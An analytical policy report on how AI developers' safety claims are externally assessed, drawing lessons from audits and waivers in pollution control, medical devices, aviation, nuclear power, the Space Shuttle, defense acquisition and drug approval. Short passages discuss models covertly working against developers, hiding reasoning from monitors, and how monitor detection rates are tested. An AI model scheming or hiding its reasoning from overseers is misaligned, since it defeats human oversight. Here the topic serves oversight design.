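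| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information | Reviewers see nearly everything but must keep confidential details private |
| Publication | No veto; METR can disclose redactions | Nothing about models that only OpenAI's staff use | A public review, which Anthropic asks for within 30 days |
| Payment | None for the autumn assessment, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs and workspace | Not barred, but reviewers should not depend entirely on AI developers |
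| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

Transluce cannot publish results on internal models, which is a serious limit because a company's internal models may be its most capable and least restricted. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disagreements to it directly. But the committee oversees OpenAI from within, so outsiders still have to trust it to act.

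### When Anthropic's policy requires a review

Anthropic must commission a full external review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is significantly redacted. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, using the judgement about automated research that METR found to be a close call. The company has also sought several reviews that its policy did not require.

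The timing also weakens the review. Outside reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of when the board and the trust do, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. A critical review could arrive a month later, when the model is already in use. Anthropic plans to work towards finishing reviews before the board and trust examine the report, but even then the executives could already have decided.

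The rules for selecting reviewers are better, because the trust must approve each reviewer, and neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The third party could find that the company skipped a step, but is not supposed to judge whether the resulting decision was sound.

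### Breaking a safety case into claims

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research suggests that assessors should try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. "The model is safe" is too broad for an assessor to test in a few months. A safety case is useful for this because it already sets out specific claims.

At OpenAI, Apollo is testing four claims about whether models work covertly against their developers:

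1. Training did not reward such behaviour.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, a year of clean logs might mean that the model didn't misbehave or that the monitors missed it. An assessor could test the fourth claim by training a model to misbehave and measuring how often the monitors detect it. If they detect 30 of 100 attempts, clean logs are weak support for the third claim, however many logs there are. A reviewer who scored the claims separately and averaged the results would miss this dependence.

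An outside assessor can already check many narrow claims, such as whether monitoring covers every agent that can reach the internet. The March assessment at Anthropic found faults of roughly this kind. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make standardised claims that others can cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. She is probably right about the broadest claims.

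Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* to show how much an audit can establish. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly examine particular systems. Level 2 gives auditors more access to non-public information and covers the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically feasible. Labeling audits by level would stop a company from presenting a brief test of one product as assurance about everything it does.

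Charnock and colleagues focus on a developer's use of its own AI. They recommend continuous assessments covering agent monitoring, security controls and alignment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Assessors would get any further information they asked for unless the company gave them a specific reason for refusing. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board and, if other routes failed, to a government body.

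### Who chooses the auditor?

Most proposals for AI auditing emphasize auditor independence, but few include an estimate of how much difference it makes. The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client.

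Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to it and left the others under the old rules for two years. The new system changed several things at once:

- The experiment assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
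- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, whatever they reported.
- Engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

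Plants under the new system also responded, cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest reduction compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

Because the plants got the whole package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The repeat checks probably contributed much of the effect, and they need not be frequent. If inspectors recheck one reading in five at random, an auditor who invents ten readings has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of having none of them rechecked.

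Repeat checks would also be harder to interpret for AI than in the experiment. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and get a comparable number, but two skilled teams trying to break a model's safeguards may get quite different results. A repeat check in AI would need to distinguish dishonesty from ordinary disagreement, perhaps by having the second team rerun the first team's tests before trying its own.

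### A certifier that saw only what PIP showed it

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. European law required a private certifier, called a notified body, to approve its quality system. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, for this. From 2001, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use.

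TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. PIP hid the industrial silicone and altered its records. The certifier did not examine the company's business records or test finished implants. Comparing PIP's purchases of approved gel with its sales of implants might have exposed the fraud without laboratory work. French government inspectors found the unapproved silicone in March 2010.

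The PIP case fits the Gujarat findings only in part. The payment arrangement gave TÜV Rheinland a reason not to upset its client, but PIP also deceived it, and a randomly assigned auditor who announced every visit might have been deceived too. PIP would have found it harder to deceive an auditor who visited unannounced and tested implants taken from a hospital shelf.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act if they saw signs of a problem. The current rules require an unannounced audit at least once every five years. That is an improvement, but a dishonest company could still sell many implants between audits.

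### Boeing's employees check Boeing's aircraft

The FAA has far too few engineers to inspect every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well and can start reviewing it early. On the 737 MAX, Boeing paid them and managed their careers while they represented the FAA.

The FAA's arrangement of having Boeing employees act on its behalf failed in the case of MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. According to the US House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing staff decided in 2013 to describe MCAS outside the company as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed.

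In 2016 Boeing raised the limit on how far its MCAS software could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA officials did not learn of the change, and Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for pilot training about it. Even a correct assessment of the original MCAS could have left the FAA knowing little about the version that went into service and was central to both fatal crashes.

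In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure. Certification documents rarely contain this kind of warning, although the figure does not show that these employees approved unsafe work. The finding also makes OpenAI's limits on contact between assessors and employees more worrying, because an engineer who is nervous about speaking up is unlikely to ask the company to arrange a meeting with assessors.

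Congress changed the system in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, such as changes to flight control software, and the FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the agency's behalf. The manufacturer still employs these people, so the reform reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

### 398 checks before loading fuel

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept much more of the checking for itself at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In 2012 it licensed the plant's owners to build two new reactors and eventually run them. Under the licence, they could not load fuel into a reactor until the NRC found that they had met every item on a list of inspections, tests and analyses.

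For Unit 3, the list had 398 items. Each one stated what the finished plant had to do, how the company would check it, and what result would count as a pass. An item might require a pump to deliver a certain flow and specify a test to measure it. The company did the work and sent the NRC a notice for each completed item. NRC inspectors based at the site watched some of the tests, examined a sample of the construction directly, and reviewed the notices.

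If the company repaired a pump after finishing an item, or discovered a fault that undermined an earlier result, it had to tell the NRC and show that the reactor still met the criterion. Inspectors also checked the construction work itself. In 2021 they found that builders had not properly separated some safety-related electrical cables, and the company had to correct the work.

On 3 August 2022 the NRC found that Unit 3 had met all the criteria, and the company began loading fuel that October. The owners paid fees towards the cost of the NRC's work, just as PIP had paid its certifier, but they could not switch to a more lenient regulator.

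The list helped because everyone knew the criteria for passing a decade before the results. OpenAI's critics had no such list when the company released Astra. Engineers knew the main ways a reactor could fail, as they did with the 777's engines, but an assessor of a new AI model would also need time to look for dangers missing from the list. A developer could still list its known safeguards, including which internal agents its monitors cover and how quickly staff must respond to an alarm.

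### Secrecy, scarce experts and delay

AI companies have good reasons to keep some evidence private, since a detailed account of a jailbreak could help attackers and details of training methods could help competitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors, limiting what they take off site, and requiring a waiting period before they join a rival. These measures protect the company while the assessor is working, but the dispute at Anthropic was over what METR could publish afterwards. A regulator with the legal power to read the full report could judge whether the redactions were justified and act on evidence that the public never sees.

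Expertise is harder to supply. In July and August 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing firms form consortia and that a supervisory body accredit them. Governments can also build up their own staff, as the European Central Bank must have done to carry out 200 on-site investigations of banks' models, but that takes years, and governments have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

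Assessment can also slow a release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for flaws that attackers could exploit, provided OpenAI doesn't use the delay to release the model before the public learns about the problem. At the Vogtle nuclear plant, the NRC reduced waiting by reviewing items as the power company finished them, and it issued its decision within days of the company's last notice. Unit 3 was years late, but mostly because of construction problems and the bankruptcy of its main contractor. Embedded assessors could similarly check monitoring and security while the developer is still training the model.

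The hardest objection is that assessors depend on the companies for access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic allows it. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Refusing payment, as METR and Transluce do, removes one source of pressure, but an assessor that relies on invitations may still hesitate to publish something that would stop it being invited back.

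METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and still got more access later, which is some evidence against the strongest version of this charge. But Anthropic could have responded differently, and another company might. A legal right of entry would help. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but its law has each developer hire its own auditor, much as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. The Federal Reserve avoided some of this problem at Wells Fargo by requiring the bank to get the Fed's approval for the outside expert.

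Illinois could go further by assigning auditors to developers at random and paying them from a fund to which all large developers contribute. Random assignment would change little at first because there are so few qualified auditors, and an auditor might still refuse to criticise a company it hoped to work with elsewhere. Central payment and repeat checks would work even with few auditors. A second team with the same access could redo a random tenth of the first team's work, and the state could publish how often the two teams disagreed.

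## How do organisations pass a gate without meeting it?

A company can pass an honest audit without meeting the original requirement if it changes the rule or arranges for an easier one to apply, because an auditor checks whether the company followed the rule that applied to it. There are at least eight ways to do this, and many are legal.

| Route | Earlier example |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the requirement | Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop before it had to keep it |
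| Read it narrowly | OpenAI decided that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need its misalignment safeguards |
| Find that the trigger was not reached | Anthropic judged, in a close call, that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating research |
| Obtain a waiver | The Federal Reserve left emergency loans out of Wells Fargo's cap |
| Substitute weaker evidence | DePuy's hip implant reached patients because it resembled its predicates |
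| Relabel the activity | Tesla carries Bay Area passengers under the kind of permit that limousine companies hold |
| Borrow another's permission | Synapse's clients offered accounts through partner banks |
| Proceed on a promise | Device makers sell products while they still owe the FDA studies |

Taking one of these routes isn't always wrong. The Federal Reserve's exception, for instance, helped small businesses get loans during a pandemic. But some routes are much harder for outsiders to spot than others. A waiver leaves a document with an official's name on it, while an organisation that decides a trigger was not reached, or renames an activity, may leave no document because it never applied for anything. A regulator that makes waivers harder to get may therefore see fewer waivers and more relabelling.

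### Unproven technology in American weapons

An official has to approve a step called Milestone B before the US Department of Defense begins full development of a major weapon. The department then commits large sums to the design, and one technology that doesn't work yet can delay everything that depends on it.

Until December 2024, the law set a strict gate at this point. Under the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* (2016), the official had to certify, after an independent review, that the technology had been "demonstrated in a relevant environment". That corresponds to level 6 on the department's nine-level technology readiness scale. The official also needed a preliminary design review, which checks whether the proposed design is feasible.

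The official could waive these requirements only if the department would otherwise be unable to meet critical national security objectives. The law attached four conditions to a waiver:

- The official could not delegate the decision.
- Congress had to receive the reasons in writing within 30 days.
- The official had to review the programme at least once a year until it met the requirements.
- Until then, the programme's budget documents had to state prominently that it had not fully met them.

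Officials still often granted waivers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined six programmes that started development in 2014. Its *Assessments of Selected Weapon Programs* reported that three had a waiver for the design review and planned to hold it later. The department argued that these programmes' designs and technologies already existed.

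One of the six, the Combat Rescue Helicopter, had a waiver for the technology requirement. Officials concluded that its technologies were mature and already in use on other weapons. They relied on a 2006 assessment of a different helicopter programme, which the department had since cancelled, and planned a new assessment for the summer after development began. The decision combined a waiver, weaker evidence and a promise to assess the technologies later. The officials may well have been right about the helicopter, but an eight-year-old study of another aircraft was poor evidence that its technologies were mature.

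Inside Defense reported that the Air Force's acquisition chief, Will Roper, had waived design reviews and risk assessments for a training jet and a new series of GPS satellites. Together, the two contracts were worth up to $16.4 billion.

The gate did have some effect. Congress added the design review requirement in 2009. Among the older programmes GAO examined, 5 of the 22 that started before the change had held the review before development, compared with 6 of the 10 that started after it. But GAO warned that when the department approves a programme that lacks the required knowledge, other programmes learn what it will accept.

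### What happens to cost and schedule

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) compared 17 programmes that had reached production by how far their costs and schedules had moved from the original estimates.

| Before development began | Change in cost | Growth in schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies at least close to mature | −5.4% | 21.5% |
| Technologies less mature | +24.0% | 42.8% |
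| Design review complete | −0.5% | 33.5% |
| Design review not complete | +65.6% | 80.5% |

In 2007, GAO similarly found that costs grew by 2.6% in programmes that began with mature technologies and by 32.3% in the others.

These differences are large, but they probably overstate the gate's effect. GAO acknowledges that 17 programmes is a small sample and that each has unusual features. Ambitious weapons are also more likely both to start with unproven technology and to run over budget for other reasons. If officials had made the ambitious programmes wait, some of the extra cost might have appeared before Milestone B instead of after it. Waiting would still have let the department find out that a technology didn't work before paying for the rest of the weapon.

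### A faster pathway and a softer law

Many expensive programmes no longer start at Milestone B. They use the "middle tier", a pathway for building prototypes or fielding weapons within five years. The law does not count a middle-tier effort as a major programme, however much it costs, so the Milestone B requirements don't apply when it starts. The department plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of the largest middle-tier efforts.

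GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this pathway between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. GAO's standard is generally level 7, a demonstration in realistic operating conditions. This is stricter than the old law's standard, so a programme at level 6 could have passed the old gate and still count as immature. But some of the 18 were at level 3 or 4.

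Another 11 programmes started without identifying any critical technologies, the new or risky ones on which a weapon depends. Identifying a technology as critical triggers an assessment of its maturity, so a programme that identifies none has nothing to assess. The Army did not identify the critical technologies for its XM30 combat vehicle until seven years after the programme joined the pathway, and then found that several were immature.

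Not all of this is evasion. Congress created the pathway because the ordinary process was slow, and building a prototype is a good way to learn whether a technology works. Under the department's policy, programmes may use the pathway to mature a capability, but it isn't meant for programmes focused mainly on developing technology. The policy sets no minimum level of maturity.

Skipping the gate hasn't reliably saved time either. The programme to replace the B-52 bomber's engines began on the fast pathway and is now expected to take 14 years to deliver an initial capability. The F-15EX fighter, which entered the pathway with mature technologies, reached full production within five years. GAO recommended that programmes on the pathway start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately, and the department agreed.

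In December 2024 Congress also rewrote the law for programmes that do go through Milestone B. The section's heading in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* used to refer to "certification required" before approval and now refers to "factors to be considered". One factor is whether somebody has demonstrated the technology in a relevant environment. The official has to confirm in writing that the department considered this, but can conclude that the technology is unproven and still approve the programme.

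The official must still make sure that there is enough information to justify starting development, and must send Congress a written record of the decision within 15 days. But officials no longer need a waiver, so Congress removed the waiver clause, and with it the yearly reviews and the warning in budget documents. Anyone who measured compliance by counting waivers would therefore find no failures. The new wording was still in force in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*.

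### Six waivers before Challenger

A waiver can also become routine while the requirement formally remains in force. Each joint in the Space Shuttle's boosters had a primary rubber O-ring to stop hot gas from escaping, and a secondary ring behind it. In 1985, engineers found that gas had eroded a secondary ring in the nozzle joint of a booster from flight 51-B, which meant that the primary ring had failed.

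NASA responded that July with a launch constraint, a rule that the shuttle could not fly until somebody had resolved the problem or formally lifted the constraint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, had both imposed the constraint and waived it for six flights in a row.

Each waiver had a technical justification. According to a document discussed at a Presidential Commission hearing, a preflight pressure test confirmed that the secondary ring was in place, and small-scale tests had shown that the rings could survive some erosion. Somebody had written on the document's last page that the "constraint can be lifted by project manager". The senior managers who reviewed Challenger's readiness did not know about the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers.

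Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The joint that failed also relied on O-rings, but it was a different type from the nozzle joint that had prompted the constraint. If Mulloy had enforced the constraint, Challenger would not have flown that day unless engineers had already resolved the nozzle problem. But they might have fixed only the nozzle joint, so enforcement would not necessarily have prevented a later accident.

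Six safe flights may have made the next waiver look reasonable, but they were weak evidence. If each flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, the chance of six safe flights would still be 53%. By the method behind the rule of three, six successes can't rule out a failure rate as high as 39%. The waivers also reversed the burden of proof. The constraint required someone to show that the joint was safe, but after several waivers an engineer who wanted to stop a launch had to explain what was different this time.

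Each of Mulloy's waivers covered a single flight, so the constraint came back automatically before the next one. This otherwise good protection did little because Mulloy could lift the constraint again without telling anyone more senior. A simple improvement would be to send the second waiver of any requirement to a higher official, and the third to someone outside the project.

### Drugs approved on a promise

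The FDA's accelerated approval programme deliberately accepts a promise of later evidence. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease after showing that it improves an indirect measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) reports that drugs reach patients about three years earlier through the programme.

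Three years matter a great deal to someone with an aggressive cancer. But 15% to 20% of the drugs later leave the market after a confirmatory trial fails to show a benefit, according to Healio. If the trial is late, patients bear the side effects and cost of such a drug for longer.

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general, examined this problem. The FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals since 1992, and 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original due date, Managed Healthcare Executive reported. Four were between five and almost 12 years late.

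The figure of a third understates the problem, because many of the 104 had trials that were not due yet. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome looked only at trials that companies had completed or should have completed by September 2021. Of those 100 trials, 54 were late, according to ConsultantLive. Companies had finished 27 of the late trials, typically a year after the deadline. Another 24 were still incomplete and typically 1.8 years overdue.

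The public pays for much of this time. Medicare and Medicaid, the US government's main health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion over a few years on 18 drugs with overdue trials (BioWorld). Some of those drugs probably work, but without the trial results nobody could say how much of the money was wasted.

The approval decision can also be a weak point. In a later review of 24 accelerated approvals, HHS OIG had concerns about three. The FDA had approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers or outside advisers. For two of them, it had considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan. A company that can choose its analysis after seeing the data is more likely to find a favourable result by chance. Two of the three drugs have since left the market, and the confirmatory trial for the third is late.

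At the end of 2022, Congress gave the FDA more authority to make sure that a confirmatory trial is under way before approving a drug, required companies to report on progress every six months, and made the procedure for withdrawing a drug clearer, according to HCPLive.

Requiring trials to start earlier is probably the most useful of these changes. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it. A company also has more reason to recruit them quickly while approval still depends on it. The counts of late trials from 2021 and 2022 can't show whether the reform worked, because the companies were acting under the old rules. Approval still doesn't lapse if the trial is late, so the FDA has to start proceedings to withdraw a drug that some patients believe is helping them.

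### High-impact AI in federal agencies

The US government has also set a gate for its own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 on "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, such as whether they receive a benefit.

An agency must apply seven minimum practices to such a use. It must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it, keep it under human oversight, offer people a way to appeal, and take account of feedback from users and the public. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place for systems already in use. An agency that cannot comply is supposed to stop using the system.

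The deadline had already moved once. A March 2024 memorandum gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to meet similar requirements. In their inventories that month, agencies reported 227 uses that could affect rights or safety, and OMB had given most of these uses extensions of up to a year. Then a new administration replaced the memorandum. An agency could therefore run a system until April 2026 without practices that were first due 16 months earlier. Some of the delay was reasonable, since agencies had only eight months to meet the first deadline and a new government is entitled to change policy, but the agencies that had prepared on time gained nothing from it.

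An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system. The agency must report the waiver to OMB, and the officer must explain in writing why following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical work. These grounds are sensible, but the officer works for the agency that wants to use the system and is also responsible for promoting the agency's use of AI.

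Agencies can also avoid the minimum practices without a waiver. Limited pilots are exempt if they meet certain conditions. An agency can also argue that the AI's output is only one of several considerations and so not a "principal basis" for the decision. That argument is weak if a caseworker accepts the software's recommendation 99 times out of 100, but an outsider would need the agency's records to know the acceptance rate. Counting waivers therefore doesn't show how many systems operate without the minimum practices.

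### When does evasion pay?

A company that cares only about money will evade a gate when:

gain from avoiding the delay > chance of detection × total penalty

Suppose a developer needs four more weeks to finish the safeguards its framework requires, and each week of delay costs it $50 million in profit. It would gain $200 million by releasing the model now. If the only penalty is a $1 million fine, the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53, the developer profits from evasion even if it is certain to be caught. The state would have to prove 200 separate violations to cancel the gain.

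Suppose the regulator can also take the model off the market for 26 weeks, which would cost the developer another $1.3 billion. The table shows how likely detection has to be to make evasion unprofitable.

| Penalty | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| $1 million fine | Even certain detection is not enough |
| $300 million fine, the EU's maximum for a company with $10 billion in turnover | 67% |
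| $1 million fine and 26 weeks off the market | 15% |

Loss of market access works better as a penalty than a fixed fine because the loss grows with the value of the product. Cruise's suspension, for example, probably hurt the company far more than its fines did.

Even a long suspension may fail to deter the companies that matter most, those furthest from meeting the requirement, because they have the most to gain from evading it. If the developer needed 16 weeks to finish its safeguards instead of four, it would gain $800 million by skipping them, and the chance of detection would have to be above 61% to deter it. To deter evasion, a suspension has to last longer than the delay the developer avoids divided by the chance of detection. If regulators catch one evasion in four, a company that skips 16 weeks of work should lose more than 64 weeks of sales.

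These numbers may overstate the cost of delay, because some customers would buy the model four weeks later. A company that is caught may also lose employees and customers, and many managers would follow the rule anyway because they think it is right. But a regulator may hesitate to withdraw a product that millions of people use, and a company that expects this will take the threat of withdrawal less seriously.

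The same condition helps explain the late drug trials. Suppose a drug earns $500 million a year and has a 20% chance of failing its confirmatory trial and leaving the market. Each year of delay is worth about $100 million to the company on average, even if it never intends to cheat. Companies may have missed deadlines for innocent reasons, such as trouble recruiting patients, but they had little financial reason to solve those problems. Manufacturers "face few consequences for delays", according to the study that counted the late trials.

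Larger penalties, however, apply only to a company that breaks a rule. A company that rewrites its own framework, or persuades a regulator to grant a waiver, has broken no rule, so its expected penalty is zero. If lawmakers raised the SB 53 fine to $1 billion and changed nothing else, developers would have a much stronger reason to follow their frameworks, but also to weaken them first. The law therefore needs rules about how a requirement may change.

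### Telling a justified exception from an evasion

Some exceptions are clearly right. In an emergency, following a rule may do more harm than breaking it. A requirement can also be mistaken, for example if it specifies a test that no longer measures the danger.

Anyone who wants to avoid a requirement can claim an emergency or a mistake, so an organisation's stated reason is often weaker evidence that an exception is genuine than how it makes the exception. An exception is more credible if the organisation publishes its reasons, the decision is independent, the exception has an expiry date, and the return to the stricter stage is automatic.

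| Exception | Published reasons | Independent decision | Expiry date | Automatic return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons waivers before 2024 | Sent to Congress | No | No, but a yearly review | No |
| Challenger waivers | No | No | After each flight | Yes, until the next waiver |
| Accelerated drug approval | Yes | Yes, by the FDA | A due date for the trial | No |
| Wells Fargo's emergency loans | Yes | Yes, by the Federal Reserve | End of the loan programmes | Yes |

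The Wells Fargo exception is the best of these, because it had all four features and the bank could not keep the benefits.

*Published reasons* for an exception let others check the argument and notice when a developer keeps reusing it. If the details would help attackers, the developer can give them to a regulator and publish only which requirement it set aside and for how long.

*An independent decision* matters most when the applicant has a lot to gain. It can be hard to arrange in an emergency, when people could die while waiting a week for a committee. A developer could instead act first and ask an outside body to confirm the exception within a few days. If the body refused, the exception would end.

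An expiry date suits an emergency, which will end, better than a mistaken requirement, which the developer should change permanently. A company is more believable if it corrects a test when it has no model waiting for release than if it does so the week before a launch. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, so outsiders had to take its reasons on trust. A developer could avoid this problem by applying a looser rule only to the next model, unless an independent body agrees that the current one can't wait.

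With *automatic return*, a temporary permission expires on a set date, so a developer that delays meeting the requirement loses the wider access. Suppose a developer normally restricts a model's advanced cyber functions to vetted defenders. During a large attack on hospitals, it gets permission to offer them to every hospital's technical staff for 30 days, before it has finished the monitoring that wider access requires. If the permission continues until someone objects, the developer has little reason to finish the monitoring, and a regulator has to take a useful tool away from hospitals to enforce the rule. If access returns to vetted defenders on day 31, the developer has to finish the monitoring or persuade the regulator to extend the permission before then to keep the tool available to all hospitals.
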